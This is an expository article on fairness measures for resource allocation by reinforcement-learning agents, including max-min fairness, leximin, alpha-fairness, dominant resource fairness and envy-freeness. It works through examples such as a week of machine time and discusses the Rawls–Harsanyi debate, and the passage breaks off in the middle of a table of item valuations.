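# Max-min fairness, envy-freeness and the Gini coefficient as diagnostics for allocation policies of learning agents

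## Allocation policies, learning agents and fairness measures

An allocation policy is a rule for dividing a scarce resource based on the current situation. Operating systems have one for processor time, mobile networks have one for bandwidth, and taxi companies have one, written down or not, for sending cars to passengers. Engineers have mostly written such rules by hand, but a program can also learn one by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward over time.

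A learned allocation policy should be checked for fairness. Mathematicians have studied fair division since the 1940s, when Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach worked out how several people could cut up a cake so that each got a due share by their own valuation. Economists and network engineers have also developed fairness tests. Three tests are now standard for learning agents: max-min fairness, which concerns the agents with the least; envy-freeness, which compares each agent's share with everyone else's; and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the outcomes are. None of the three comes from machine learning, so using them there requires some care about what is being measured.

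### One allocator or many agents

Sometimes a single learned program allocates the resource, as in data centres. In *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025), reinforcement learning sets the priorities of jobs waiting for a shared cluster of graphics processors, and an optimisation program plans where the jobs should run. Over 100 consecutive batches of 256 jobs, some batches hardly waited and others accumulated hundreds of hours of delay, which helps explain why a fixed rule struggles. *Learning to Score* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the existing scheduler and using reinforcement learning only to adjust the weights in the scheduler's scoring functions, partly because a fully learned scheduler raises safety concerns in live use.

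A central allocator can also use estimates that the recipients have learned. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes a system in which each agent estimates the long-run reward (Q-value) of every action available to it and sends these estimates to an arbitrator. The arbitrator then picks one action per agent to maximize the sum of the Q-values without exceeding the supply of any resource. The test cases include ridesharing and homelessness prevention.

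Without an arbitrator, an allocation still results when several agents, each with its own policy, compete for the same resource. Some rule has to settle clashes, usually first come, first served or a random tie-break, but no single program computes who gets what. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version, the Honey-Jar Game, in which two to ten learning agents compete repeatedly for exclusive access to one valuable resource. If the shares turn out lopsided, the cause is the combination of policies, not any one rule.

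### Rewards, policies and returns

In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) use a toy version of job scheduling in which four agents share a five-by-five grid with a single resource on one square. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. An agent on the resource's square gets a reward of 1 for that step, and every other agent gets 0. Two agents cannot stand on the same square, so at most one gets a reward at each step. Each episode, or complete run, lasts 1,000 steps.

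An agent's policy is the rule that picks its action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. In this grid, the policy's input is the three-by-three patch of squares around the agent. A joint policy is one policy for each agent. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which here is the number of steps it spends on the resource. The return vector lists the returns of all the agents. For example, it could be (500, 300, 150, 0) if the first agent held the resource half the time and the last never reached it.

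The general model behind such examples is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It goes back to game theory, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, made the case for it as a model of learning agents in 1994. A Markov game has four ingredients:

- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent;
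- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
- a reward function for each agent, which likewise depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

Agent i tries to maximise its expected return, in general a discounted one:

Gᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

where rᵢ(t) is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain total. Researchers often train with one version and report another: Jiang and Lu trained with γ at 0.98 and then scored the finished agents on their plain average reward per step.

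The older single-agent model treats other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman argued that this breaks down when the other agents adapt too. In many Markov games, no policy is best against every opponent, because a policy's performance depends on what the other agents do. An agent's share of an allocation therefore depends on the joint policy, and that agent's policy alone does not determine it.

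The entries of the return vector can belong to parties other than the programs that act. When a traffic light is the agent, for example, the entries can describe how long drivers wait. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep one reward per user, where a user may be a person or a group, and treat one user per agent as a special case. With a central scheduler, the entries likewise belong to the recipients, which need not be learning agents.

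### What the total leaves open

Training a group of agents usually aims to maximize the utilitarian total, the sum of all their returns. Maximizing the average is equivalent when the number of agents is fixed. The total measures how much the group collected but not how much each agent collected, so in the grid, (250, 250, 250, 250) and (1,000, 0, 0, 0) both have a total of 1,000.

In practice, maximizing the total often favors an unequal split. Only one agent can occupy the resource at a time, so sharing requires handovers, which Jiang and Lu note inevitably reduce its use. An agent that arrives early and never leaves therefore helps the total. They saw roughly this when each agent pursued its own reward. The resource was busy 96% of the time, the highest figure of any method they tried, but averaged over five training runs, the best-off agent held it 88% of the time and the worst-off got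 nothing. Training all four agents on their shared average reward reduced the inequality but did not eliminate it. The best-off agent then had the resource 46% of the time and the worst-off 5%, while overall use fell to 84%.

Other researchers also describe how a summed objective can hide unequal treatment. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn of "leader-follower" dynamics, where maximising the sum marginalises some agents. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, give the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle for the whole episode. The team's score looks perfect, although the other robots carry the extra load. Zimmer and colleagues object that a sum hides the conflict between users' interests.

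Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard than the highest total. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it gives every agent at least as much and some agent more. Any outcome with the highest possible total is Pareto efficient, because an improvement that hurt nobody would raise the total further, but a Pareto-efficient outcome can have a lower total. In the grid, agents that take turns and lose a step or two at each handover may have a lower total than a monopolist, yet there may be no way to give one of them more time without taking it from another.

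Efficiency in this sense doesn't guarantee a decent split either, since the monopolist's (1,000, 0, 0, 0) is efficient. Zimmer and colleagues still include efficiency in their notion of fairness, because a standard based only on equality would rank giving every user nothing as equal to giving every user 100.

### Diagnostics and training objectives

A diagnostic is a number that an evaluator computes on a finished policy. The evaluator runs the policy for some episodes, records the return vectors and applies a formula to them, without changing the policy. A training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase. The same formula can serve as either, so they are easy to confuse, but a policy trained on a quantity may still score badly on it.

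Jiang and Lu tried to help the worst-off agent in their grid by training every agent on the lowest return in the group. That agent got the resource 7% of the time, and the resource sat unused for more than half of each episode. Their own method rewards each agent more when average use is high and when its own use is close to that average. Although this reward has no term for the minimum, the worst-off agent got the resource 18% of the time, and the resource was in use 90% of the time. They explain that training on the minimum did worse because the lowest return depends on all the agents, which makes it hard for any one of them to raise it. A single central policy controlling all four agents should have fixed that problem, but such a policy is much harder to train. When trained on the minimum, it left the worst-off agent with nothing and the resource in use 12% of the time.

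Xu and colleagues use one measure as the training objective and others as diagnostics. Their objective has a parameter, α. At α = 0 it is the utilitarian total, and as α grows it gives more weight to the agent with the lowest return. Each agent's gains are weighted by roughly one divided by its expected return raised to the power α, so at α = 1 an agent with an expected return of 5 counts four times as much as an agent with an expected return of 20. To evaluate the trained agents, they report the total number of apples collected in two simulated harvesting games and the Gini coefficient. Higher α generally went with lower inequality, though one of their two algorithms broke the pattern at α = 1.5, probably because it was hard to tune. Training also became unstable above α = 1, since the objective then depends heavily on whichever agents are learning worst. A training objective has to give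 the learner a usable signal, but a diagnostic only has to describe what happened, so it can be hard to optimise.

Diagnostics are useful even for policies trained for fairness. Wang and Xie point out that training only acts on situations that come up during training, so it can neither prevent nor detect an unfair episode that starts from a new situation. Their tool takes a trained policy and searches for such episodes, scoring each with Jain's index. This index is related to the measures treated here and equals 1 when all agents collect the same reward and 1/n when one of n agents collects everything. When each method was given 18,000 episodes, the tool found on average about three times as many unfair ones as the best rival method.

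A fairness measure can influence allocations without being a training objective. Kumar and Yeoh's arbitrator includes a fairness score when choosing an allocation, with no retraining. Fairness diagnostics may also miss poor coordination. In the Honey-Jar Game, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that trained agents often coordinated substantially worse than agents acting at random, yet consistently scored well on conventional fairness metrics.

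### A week of machine time

The rest of the argument uses an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a learned scheduler divides one week of time on a shared machine among three agents, A, B and C. An agent may value some hours more than others. C's jobs, for instance, might need a lot of memory, which is mostly free at night. An agent's bundle is the set of hours it receives. Valuations are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the hours in it.

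The scheduler could follow any of three policies, P, Q or R. Each row of the table shows how one agent values all three bundles under one policy. The figure in bold is the agent's value for the bundle it gets, which is also its return for the week.

| Policy | Agent | A's bundle | B's bundle | C's bundle | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | **6** | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| P | B | 10 | **6** | 5 | 21 |
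| P | C | 10 | 8 | **6** | 24 |
| Q | A | **7** | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Q | B | 4 | **9** | 8 | 21 |
| Q | C | 3 | 1 | **20** | 24 |
| R | A | **5** | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| R | B | 4 | **15** | 2 | 21 |
| R | C | 5 | 3 | **16** | 24 |

The last column is the same under every policy because the scheduler divides the same week each time. The whole week is worth 18 to A, 21 to B and 24 to C. The return vectors are (6, 6, 6) for P, (7, 9, 20) for Q and (5, 15, 16) for R.

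The total returns are 18 for P and 36 for both Q and R. Adding the returns assumes that a point counts the same for A as for C, which the designer decides when writing the reward functions. An operator who looked only at the total would reject P but could not choose between Q and R. Pareto efficiency also rules out P, because moving from P to Q raises all three returns. Neither Q nor R dominates the other, because moving from Q to R gives B six more points but takes two from A and four from C. Whether some fourth division would dominate both depends on the values of individual hours, which the table does not give.

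An allocation is max-min fair if no agent's return can rise without lowering that of an agent who has as little or less. It is envy-free if no agent values another agent's bundle more than its own. The Gini coefficient measures the average gap between two agents' returns relative to the average return. It can be computed from the bold figures alone. Checking max-min fairness also requires some knowledge of which other divisions are possible, and checking envy-freeness requires every value in a policy's three rows.

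## Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness comes from communication networks, where engineers use it to share a link's capacity among competing data streams, called flows. An allocation is max-min fair if nobody can get more without reducing the share of someone who has the same amount or less. People often shorten this to "make the smallest share as large as possible", but that condition is weaker because it can leave the larger shares undetermined, even on a single link.

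### Progressive filling

Suppose a link can carry 10 units of data per second, and three flows have demands of 2, 4 and 10. Equal shares of 3⅓ would waste capacity, because the first flow can use only 2. The standard method, progressive filling, starts every flow at zero and raises all the rates at the same pace:

1. All three rates rise to 2. The link now carries 6 units. The first flow has met its demand and stops there.
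2. The other two rates keep rising together. At 4 each, the link carries 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 units and is full. The second flow happens to reach its demand at the same moment.
3. The third flow could use 6 more units, but none are left, so the result is (2, 4, 4).

This allocation passes the test because the first two flows have all they can use, and the third could gain only by reducing the share of a flow that has no more than it does.

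The allocation (2, 3, 5) also fills the link and has a smallest share of 2, which is the largest possible because the first flow cannot use more. But it is not max-min fair, because the second flow could go from 3 to 4 if the third, which has more, dropped from 5 to 4. The smallest share does not reflect this because it belongs to the first flow, and the unfairness is between the other two.

Max-min fairness doesn't require equality either. If we add a second link, so that link X carries 10 units and link Y carries 4, we can have one flow that crosses both links, one that uses only X and one that uses only Y. Each could use any amount. Progressive filling raises all three to 2 units, which fills Y and stops both flows on it. The flow that uses only X continues to 8. It gets four times as much as each of the others, but reducing it wouldn't help them, because Y limits them.

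### Leximin

A max-min fair allocation is unique when it exists, but sometimes none exists. For example, if two agents want the same indivisible hour on a machine, one gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent with 0 could always gain at the expense of the agent with 1, so neither way of assigning the hour is max-min fair.

Leximin, a closely related rule, handles such cases. It first maximises the lowest amount, then the second lowest among the allocations still tied, and so on. Between (2, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 5), the lowest amounts tie at 2 and the second lowest are 4 and 3, so leximin selects (2, 4, 4). The two allocations of the indivisible hour tie completely, so leximin allows either. Whenever a max-min fair allocation exists, leximin selects it.

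Leximin gives absolute priority to those who are worse off. Gibson (2021), in a paper on healthcare, discusses an example in which leximin ranks (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2). The worst-off person has 2 either way, so one extra unit for the second-worst-off person outweighs 49 for the best-off. Baser, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence*, found a milder version of this in a simulated fleet of devices sharing cloud computing power to run image classifiers. Leximin gave the best result for the least accurate device, while less strict rules did better for the most accurate ones.

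### Several resources at once

Users of a computing cluster need processors, memory and disk space in different proportions. Maximising the smallest number of processors any user receives would ignore users whose work depends on memory. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness as a solution. A user's dominant resource is the one for which their tasks take up the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule applies max-min fairness to those fractions.

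Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Maria's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Tom's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his is processors. The scheduler repeatedly gives the next task to whoever has the smaller dominant share:

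| Step | Task goes to | Maria's share of memory | Tom's share of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria (tie) | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2 | Tom | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| 3 | Maria | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 4 | Tom | 4/9 | 6/9 |
| 5 | Maria | 6/9 | 6/9 |

All 9 processors are now busy, so the process stops with three tasks for Maria and two for Tom. If each had taken half the cluster, Maria could have run two whole tasks and Tom one. The rule also gives users no reason to misstate their needs, which cloud operators have seen users try to do.

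### Rawls and the worst-off

Many papers on fair learning trace max-min fairness to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, their talents or their wealth, a situation he calls the original position. One of his answers is the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

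Rawls's difference principle has a narrower scope than its use in engineering suggests. Gibson stresses that it applies to what Rawls called the basic structure, the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and the gains from cooperation. It also accompanies another principle, which guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Rawls measured advantage in primary goods, such as income and wealth, which people want whatever their plans in life, rather than in happiness or utility. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that Rawls's later defence of the principle starts from an equal division of income and wealth and uses it as the benchmark for judging whether everyone has gained.

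The word "maximin" also has two meanings. In decision theory it is the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Rawls also used the word for his criterion of equity, and in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) he called the rule and the criterion "two very different things". The economist John Harsanyi attacked the decision rule with the example of a New Yorker who turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. That is a good argument against extreme caution, but it doesn't settle how to divide machine time among three agents when no uncertainty is involved.

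### The agent that gains little from each unit

Harsanyi's other objection does apply to divisions. Suppose three agents share ten hours of machine time. Two are fast and earn 1 point per hour each, while the third is slow and earns 0.1. The lowest return is highest when all three returns are equal, which means giving each fast agent 50 minutes and the slow one 8 hours 20 minutes, so that each earns about 0.83 points. With equal hours, they would earn 3.33, 3.33 and 0.33. Compared with that, the fast agents together give up five points so that the slow one can gain half a point. If the slow agent earned only 0.01 points per hour, it would get about 9.8 of the ten hours.

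Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would extend that patient's life by only a few months. Harsanyi thinks it should go to the patient it would restore to health.

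Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", which was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that his examples don't depend on scale, since a country faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people when it decides whether its health budget should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. Harsanyi is right that the number of people can't be what matters. Gibson's reading of Rawls gives a better reply, that the principle concerns the terms on which people cooperate and cannot be reduced to a formula for distributing things. But if that reply works, the principle doesn't cover a scheduler's weekly division of machine time either, and engineers who want max-min fairness there need a reason other than Rawls's authority.

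Rawls also appealed to Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. On this view, refusing someone a benefit because others would gain more from it would use that person as a means. Harsanyi found this argument forced and added that it also counts against Rawls, because sacrificing one person's urgent need to another's trivial one would be a worse violation.

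A more practical reply is to change what the criterion measures. If it measures hours, as the network version measures bandwidth, every agent gets 3 hours 20 minutes and the slow agent gets no extra time. Rawls's primary goods work in a similar way. But under equal hours the slow agent earns a tenth of what the others earn, with no compensation. Applying max-min fairness to learning agents therefore requires a choice between measuring resources and measuring returns, and most of the research has chosen returns, which leaves it open to Harsanyi's objection. Harsanyi still accepted maximin as a rough guide for practical problems such as setting income tax rates, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons of utility between people.

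### Alpha-fairness

There are also intermediate positions between the total and the minimum. The α-fair objective of Xu and colleagues, which they borrow from network research, covers the whole range. Each agent's amount x contributes

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α), or ln x when α = 1,

and the best allocation is the one with the largest sum of contributions. At α = 0 the sum is the plain total. At α = 1 the result is proportional fairness, an allocation from which no change can produce a positive sum of percentage gains and losses. As α grows without limit, the solution approaches max-min fairness. This happens because the weight on an agent's gains, 1/x^α, falls off ever more steeply as x rises. At α = 10, a gain for an agent with 2 units counts 1,024 times as much as the same gain for an agent with 4.

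In the example with two fast agents and a slow one, each agent's hours come out proportional to its points per hour raised to the power (1−α)/α:

| α | Hours for each fast agent | Hours for the slow agent | Slow agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 6.13 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 7.99 | 0.80 |
| no limit (max-min) | 0.83 | 8.33 | 0.83 |

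At α = 0 the slow agent gets nothing. At α = 1 the agents' speeds don't affect the allocation, because moving an hour from one agent to another costs the first 30% and gains the second 30%, whatever each earns per hour. A designer who finds the max-min result excessive can therefore choose a smaller α, although the theory doesn't determine which one.

When α is 1 or more, the formula needs positive returns, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every expected return. The minimum itself works even if some returns are zero or negative.

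### From allocations to policies

To apply the criterion to learned behaviour, researchers replace each agent's amount with its expected return and search over joint policies:

maximise, over joint policies π, the smallest of G₁(π), …, Gₙ(π),

where Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return under π. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this objective among the popular fairness measures in the field. Strictly, it carries over only the shortened version of max-min fairness, so two joint policies with returns (2, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 5) would tie.

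They would even tie with (2, 2, 2). Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, list four conditions that a fairness measure for policies should meet. The minimum fails one of them, which is that a Pareto improvement must always raise the score.

In 2014, Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, had already repaired this by adding a small multiple of the total. Their objective is

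minᵢ Gᵢ(π) + (ε/n) · (G₁(π) + … + Gₙ(π)),

with ε a very small positive number. The best policy under this objective must be Pareto efficient. If another policy were better for some agent and worse for none, its minimum would be at least as high and its total higher, so it would have the better score. But the added term isn't leximin. It breaks ties by the total and not by the second-lowest return, so (2, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 5) still tie, and (2, 3, 6) would beat both.

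### Computing the fairest policy

Standard reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This works when the objective is a sum of rewards but not when it is the minimum across agents, because which agent is worst off depends on the whole episode.

Zhang and Shah avoid the problem by optimising the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often each joint action occurs in each state, with later steps discounted. Each agent's expected return is a sum of these frequencies weighted by its rewards, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program, which standard software solves well. The program maximises a number z, plus the small efficiency term, provided that every agent's return is at least z and the frequencies are consistent with the environment's transitions. Dividing each frequency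 by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking that joint action there.

The linear program becomes very large as the number of agents and states grows, so Zhang and Shah also recast the problem as a game between two players. The first player chooses a joint policy, the second chooses an agent, and the first player's payoff is that agent's return plus the efficiency term. The second player does best by choosing the worst-off agent, so the first player does best by maximizing the minimum return plus the efficiency term. The algorithm solves the game for a small set of policies and agents, adds a new policy or agent that would help either player, and repeats until there is none.

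Max-min fairness has been tested on a simulated factory line where work cells pass resources to their neighbours. With four cells and 20 units of resource, maximising the total return gave the cells 117, 184, 291 and 444. When no cell passed anything on, the returns were between 180 and 235. The fair policy gave every cell 251, with a total less than 4% below the maximum. A production line moves at the speed of its slowest cell, so the minimum return is close to what matters here. The linear program took 22 minutes. The game method took 35 seconds and found a policy whose minimum return was about 4% lower.

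### Learning with a max-min objective

Zhang and Shah's methods need a full model of the environment, which a learning system usually lacks. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by giving each objective, or agent, a weight. For fixed weights, the learner has an ordinary problem with a single weighted reward. The algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights towards whichever objective is doing worst.

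Park and colleagues use a small example to show that finding the right weights isn't enough. One action gives the two objectives rewards of (3, 0), a second gives (0, 3) and a third gives (1, 1). The weights settle at one half each, and under those weights always taking the first action is as good as always taking the second, although either policy leaves one objective with nothing. Their method therefore adds a bonus for randomness, which brings the policy close to an even mix of the first two actions, a mix that gives each objective an average of 1.5 per step.

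Two other papers prove how fast a learner can approach the best max-min policy. Both measure regret, the gap between the best achievable minimum and the minimum under the current policy, summed over all training episodes. Mandal and Gan's algorithm keeps a running estimate of how the environment responds to actions, with a margin of error. Before each episode, it considers every environment within that margin and picks the policy with the highest minimum in the most favourable one. The agents do well if this optimism was justified, and otherwise the episode produces data that corrects the estimate.

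With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret grows no faster than roughly H²S√(AT), leaving out logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound on this average is 2,000/√T. No return can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative before 40,000 episodes, and it falls to 1 only after four million. Real learners may do much better, since the bound covers the worst case.

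*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) covers the whole α-fair family with a similar optimistic method that is easier to compute. For max-min fairness, the main term of its bound matches Mandal and Gan's. For finite α, the bound contains a factor of 1/ε^α, where ε is now the smallest return any agent can have. If that return is 0.1, the factor is 100 at α = 2 and 100,000 at α = 5. By these guarantees, a large finite α can therefore be harder to learn than max-min fairness.

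The bounds apply when one central learner chooses every action and the states are few enough to list. If each agent has its own action, the learner must consider every combination of actions, so Mandal and Gan's regret bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. Its factor √A is 2 for one agent with four actions and 1,024 for ten such agents. Neither bound covers separate neural networks that are each trained to maximize the group's minimum, the setting where Jiang and Lu's agents left the resource idle more than half the time.

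### What the lowest return tells an auditor

In the week of machine time, the lowest return is 7 under policy Q and 5 under R, both received by A, and 6 under P, where all three agents have equal returns. If P, Q and R were the only options, Q would also be max-min fair in the full sense, because A and C have their highest returns under Q, and B could gain only by switching to R, which would lower the return of A, who has less than B.

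The lowest return, Q, gives an auditor a floor for every agent. If Q is 7, every agent got at least 7, however many agents there are, and no average can guarantee that. Q is also easy to explain to the people affected. Estimating Q requires a large enough sample, because noise tends to push an estimated minimum down.

The figure gives no other information about the other agents. Q would score 7 if its returns were (7, 7, 7) or (7, 500, 500). P ranks above R because A has one more point under P, although B and C each have more than twice as much under R. The auditor can list all the returns from lowest to highest with no extra work, which allows a leximin comparison. This at least detects differences among the higher returns when the minimums are equal.

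A low minimum also doesn't show that the policy is at fault. The worst-off agent may have lost out to the others, or it may be like the slow agent, which earns little however many hours it gets. To tell these apart, the auditor has to know what the agent could have earned under a different policy.

The ranking also depends on the scale of each agent's rewards. Suppose the designer had counted each of A's points as two. The returns would be (14, 9, 20) for Q, (12, 6, 6) for P and (10, 15, 16) for R, with minimums of 9, 6 and 10. R would move from last place to first, although every agent's hours would be the same. The product of the returns, known as Nash welfare, ranks the policies Q, R, P on either scale. Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare is essentially the only measure that meets all four of their conditions. An auditor who reports the lowest return should also report how the designer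 set the reward scales.

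## Envy-freeness

When the lowest return decided the ranking, doubling A's points moved policy R from last place to first, although nobody's hours changed. Envy-freeness avoids this problem because each comparison of bundles uses only one agent's values, so nobody has to decide whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for C.

In symbols, Xᵢ is agent i's bundle and vᵢ(X) is the value agent i places on a bundle X. The allocation is envy-free if

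vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j.

Multiplying all of agent i's values by the same positive number does not change whether the inequality holds. An agent envies another when it values the other's bundle more than its own, and the term does not imply any feeling. Checking an allocation among n agents takes n(n − 1) comparisons, which is 6 for three agents and 9,900 for a hundred. The check also requires each agent's values for the other agents' bundles, which an ordinary log of returns does not contain.

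Two people can reach an envy-free division if one cuts and the other chooses. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) traces the method to the Book of Genesis, where Abraham and Lot divide the land of Canaan. Abraham splits the land into two pieces that he values equally, so he doesn't mind which one Lot takes. Envy-free division is harder with three people. George Gamow and Marvin Stern's 1958 book *Puzzle-Math* discusses three people sharing brandy who disagree about which glass holds the most. The economist Duncan Foley applied envy-freeness to the allocation of goods in 1967, and in 1974 Hal Varian studied how to combine it with efficiency.

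### The three policies, pair by pair

Under policy P, A values its own bundle at 6 and B's at 8, so A envies B by 2. The same check on every other pair gives this table:

| Policy | A envies | B envies | C envies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | B by 2 | A by 4 | A by 4, B by 2 |
| Q | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| R | B by 2, C by 1 | nobody | nobody |

Only Q is envy-free, and only by a narrow margin. A values its own bundle just 1 point more than B's, and B values its own just 1 point more than C's. Under P, every agent envies another even though all three receive the same return.

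A and B envy each other under P, so they could swap bundles. A's return would rise from 6 to 8 and B's from 6 to 10, while C would keep its 6. An auditor can therefore tell from P's rows that P is not Pareto efficient, without knowing about Q. C would still envy both A and B after the swap.

### Proportional shares

An agent's proportional share is one n-th of the value it places on everything being divided. If values are additive and the allocation hands out the whole resource, envy-freeness guarantees every agent at least this much. The proof takes one line of addition. Agent i values its own bundle at least as much as X₁, at least as much as X₂, and so on up to Xₙ. Adding these n inequalities gives

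n · vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(X₁) + vᵢ(X₂) + … + vᵢ(Xₙ).

Because values are additive, the right-hand side is agent i's value for the whole resource. Dividing by n gives the result.

In the week of machine time, the proportional shares are 6 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C. Q gives them 7, 9 and 20. R gives A only 5, so even an auditor who knew nothing about the other bundles could conclude that A envies someone.

With three or more agents, a proportional allocation can still leave some agents envious. Under P, A gets exactly its proportional share of 6 but envies B, because A values B's bundle above 6 and C's below 6. With two agents, proportionality does imply envy-freeness, since an agent that values its own bundle at half the total or more must value the other bundle at half or less.

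An envy-free allocation can give agents less than their proportional share when items are worth more together than apart. Suppose two agents share two hours on a machine, and each has a job that needs both hours and earns 10 points. If each agent gets one hour, neither envies the other, because one hour is worth nothing to either. Both earn 0 points, but the proportional share is 5.

### Equitability

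An allocation is equitable if every agent gets the same value from its own bundle. Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, describe the difference in terms of who does the comparing: envy-freeness compares bundles within one agent's valuation, and equitability compares values across agents. Two agents, D and E, and two shifts on a machine are enough to separate them:

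| Agent | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 6 |

Suppose D values the day shift at 6 points and the night shift at 4, while E values them at 4 and 6. If D gets the day and E the night, both get 6 and neither envies the other. If they trade shifts, both get 4, which is still equitable, but each envies the other. Now suppose the designer doubles E's points, so that E values the day at 8 and the night at 12. The first arrangement is still envy-free but no longer equitable, since D gets 6 and E gets 12.

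P is equitable, but in the same unsatisfactory way as the second arrangement. Q is far from equitable, with returns of 7, 9 and 20. Hosseini and colleagues reduce the dependence on scale by assuming that all agents place the same value on the whole resource. Rescaling the week this way does not make Q equitable, since A gets 39% of its maximum, B 43% and C 83%. Q is still envy-free, because A would not want C's hours. Envy-freeness therefore does not address an operator's concern that some agents end up much more satisfied than others.

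### When an envy-free division exists

If resources are divisible, an allocator can ensure envy-freeness by giving every agent an equal share of each one, since no agent envies a bundle identical to its own. It is harder to also avoid the waste that comes from ignoring what each agent wants.

Economists solve this with competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, the approach associated with Varian's paper. Every agent receives the same budget of artificial money, and the allocator looks for prices at which the agents' favourite affordable bundles exactly use up the supply. Suppose agents D and E share a machine with 12 day hours and 6 night hours. D earns 3 points per day hour and 1 per night hour, while E earns 1 point for any hour. Each gets 9 tokens, and every hour costs one token. D spends all its tokens on day hours. E is indifferent between day and night, so it can take the remaining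 3 day hours and all 6 night hours. D earns 27 points and E earns 9.

Neither agent envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to. The division is also Pareto efficient. Suppose another division made D better off and E no worse off. D's new bundle would cost more than 9 tokens, because otherwise D would have bought it already. E's new bundle would cost at least 9, because otherwise E could have bought it and spent the leftover tokens on more hours. Together the two bundles would cost more than 18 tokens, but all the hours cost exactly 18, so no such division exists. An equal split, with 6 day hours and 3 night hours each, is also envy-free, but D earns only 21 and E still earns 9.

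The hours in a real week can differ in value to an agent, and two agents can disagree about which hours are best. Mathematicians call such a resource a cake. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) gives a method for finding an exactly envy-free division of any cake among any number of agents. The method asks each agent how much a given piece is worth to them, or where they would cut to get a piece of a given worth. For n agents, the number of questions grows no faster than n³, compared with n⁶ log n for the best earlier method, and Ye proves that no deterministic method can do better than n³. So if the scheduler can cut the machine's week anywhere, an envy-free division always exists, and the envy under P and R is avoidable.

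Indivisible items are different. If two agents both want a single item, whoever misses out envies the other. The problem isn't limited to one prized item, as an example by Shams, Beynier and colleagues (2019), in *Fair in the Eyes of Others*, shows. Three agents share six items and value them as follows:

| Agent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
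| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

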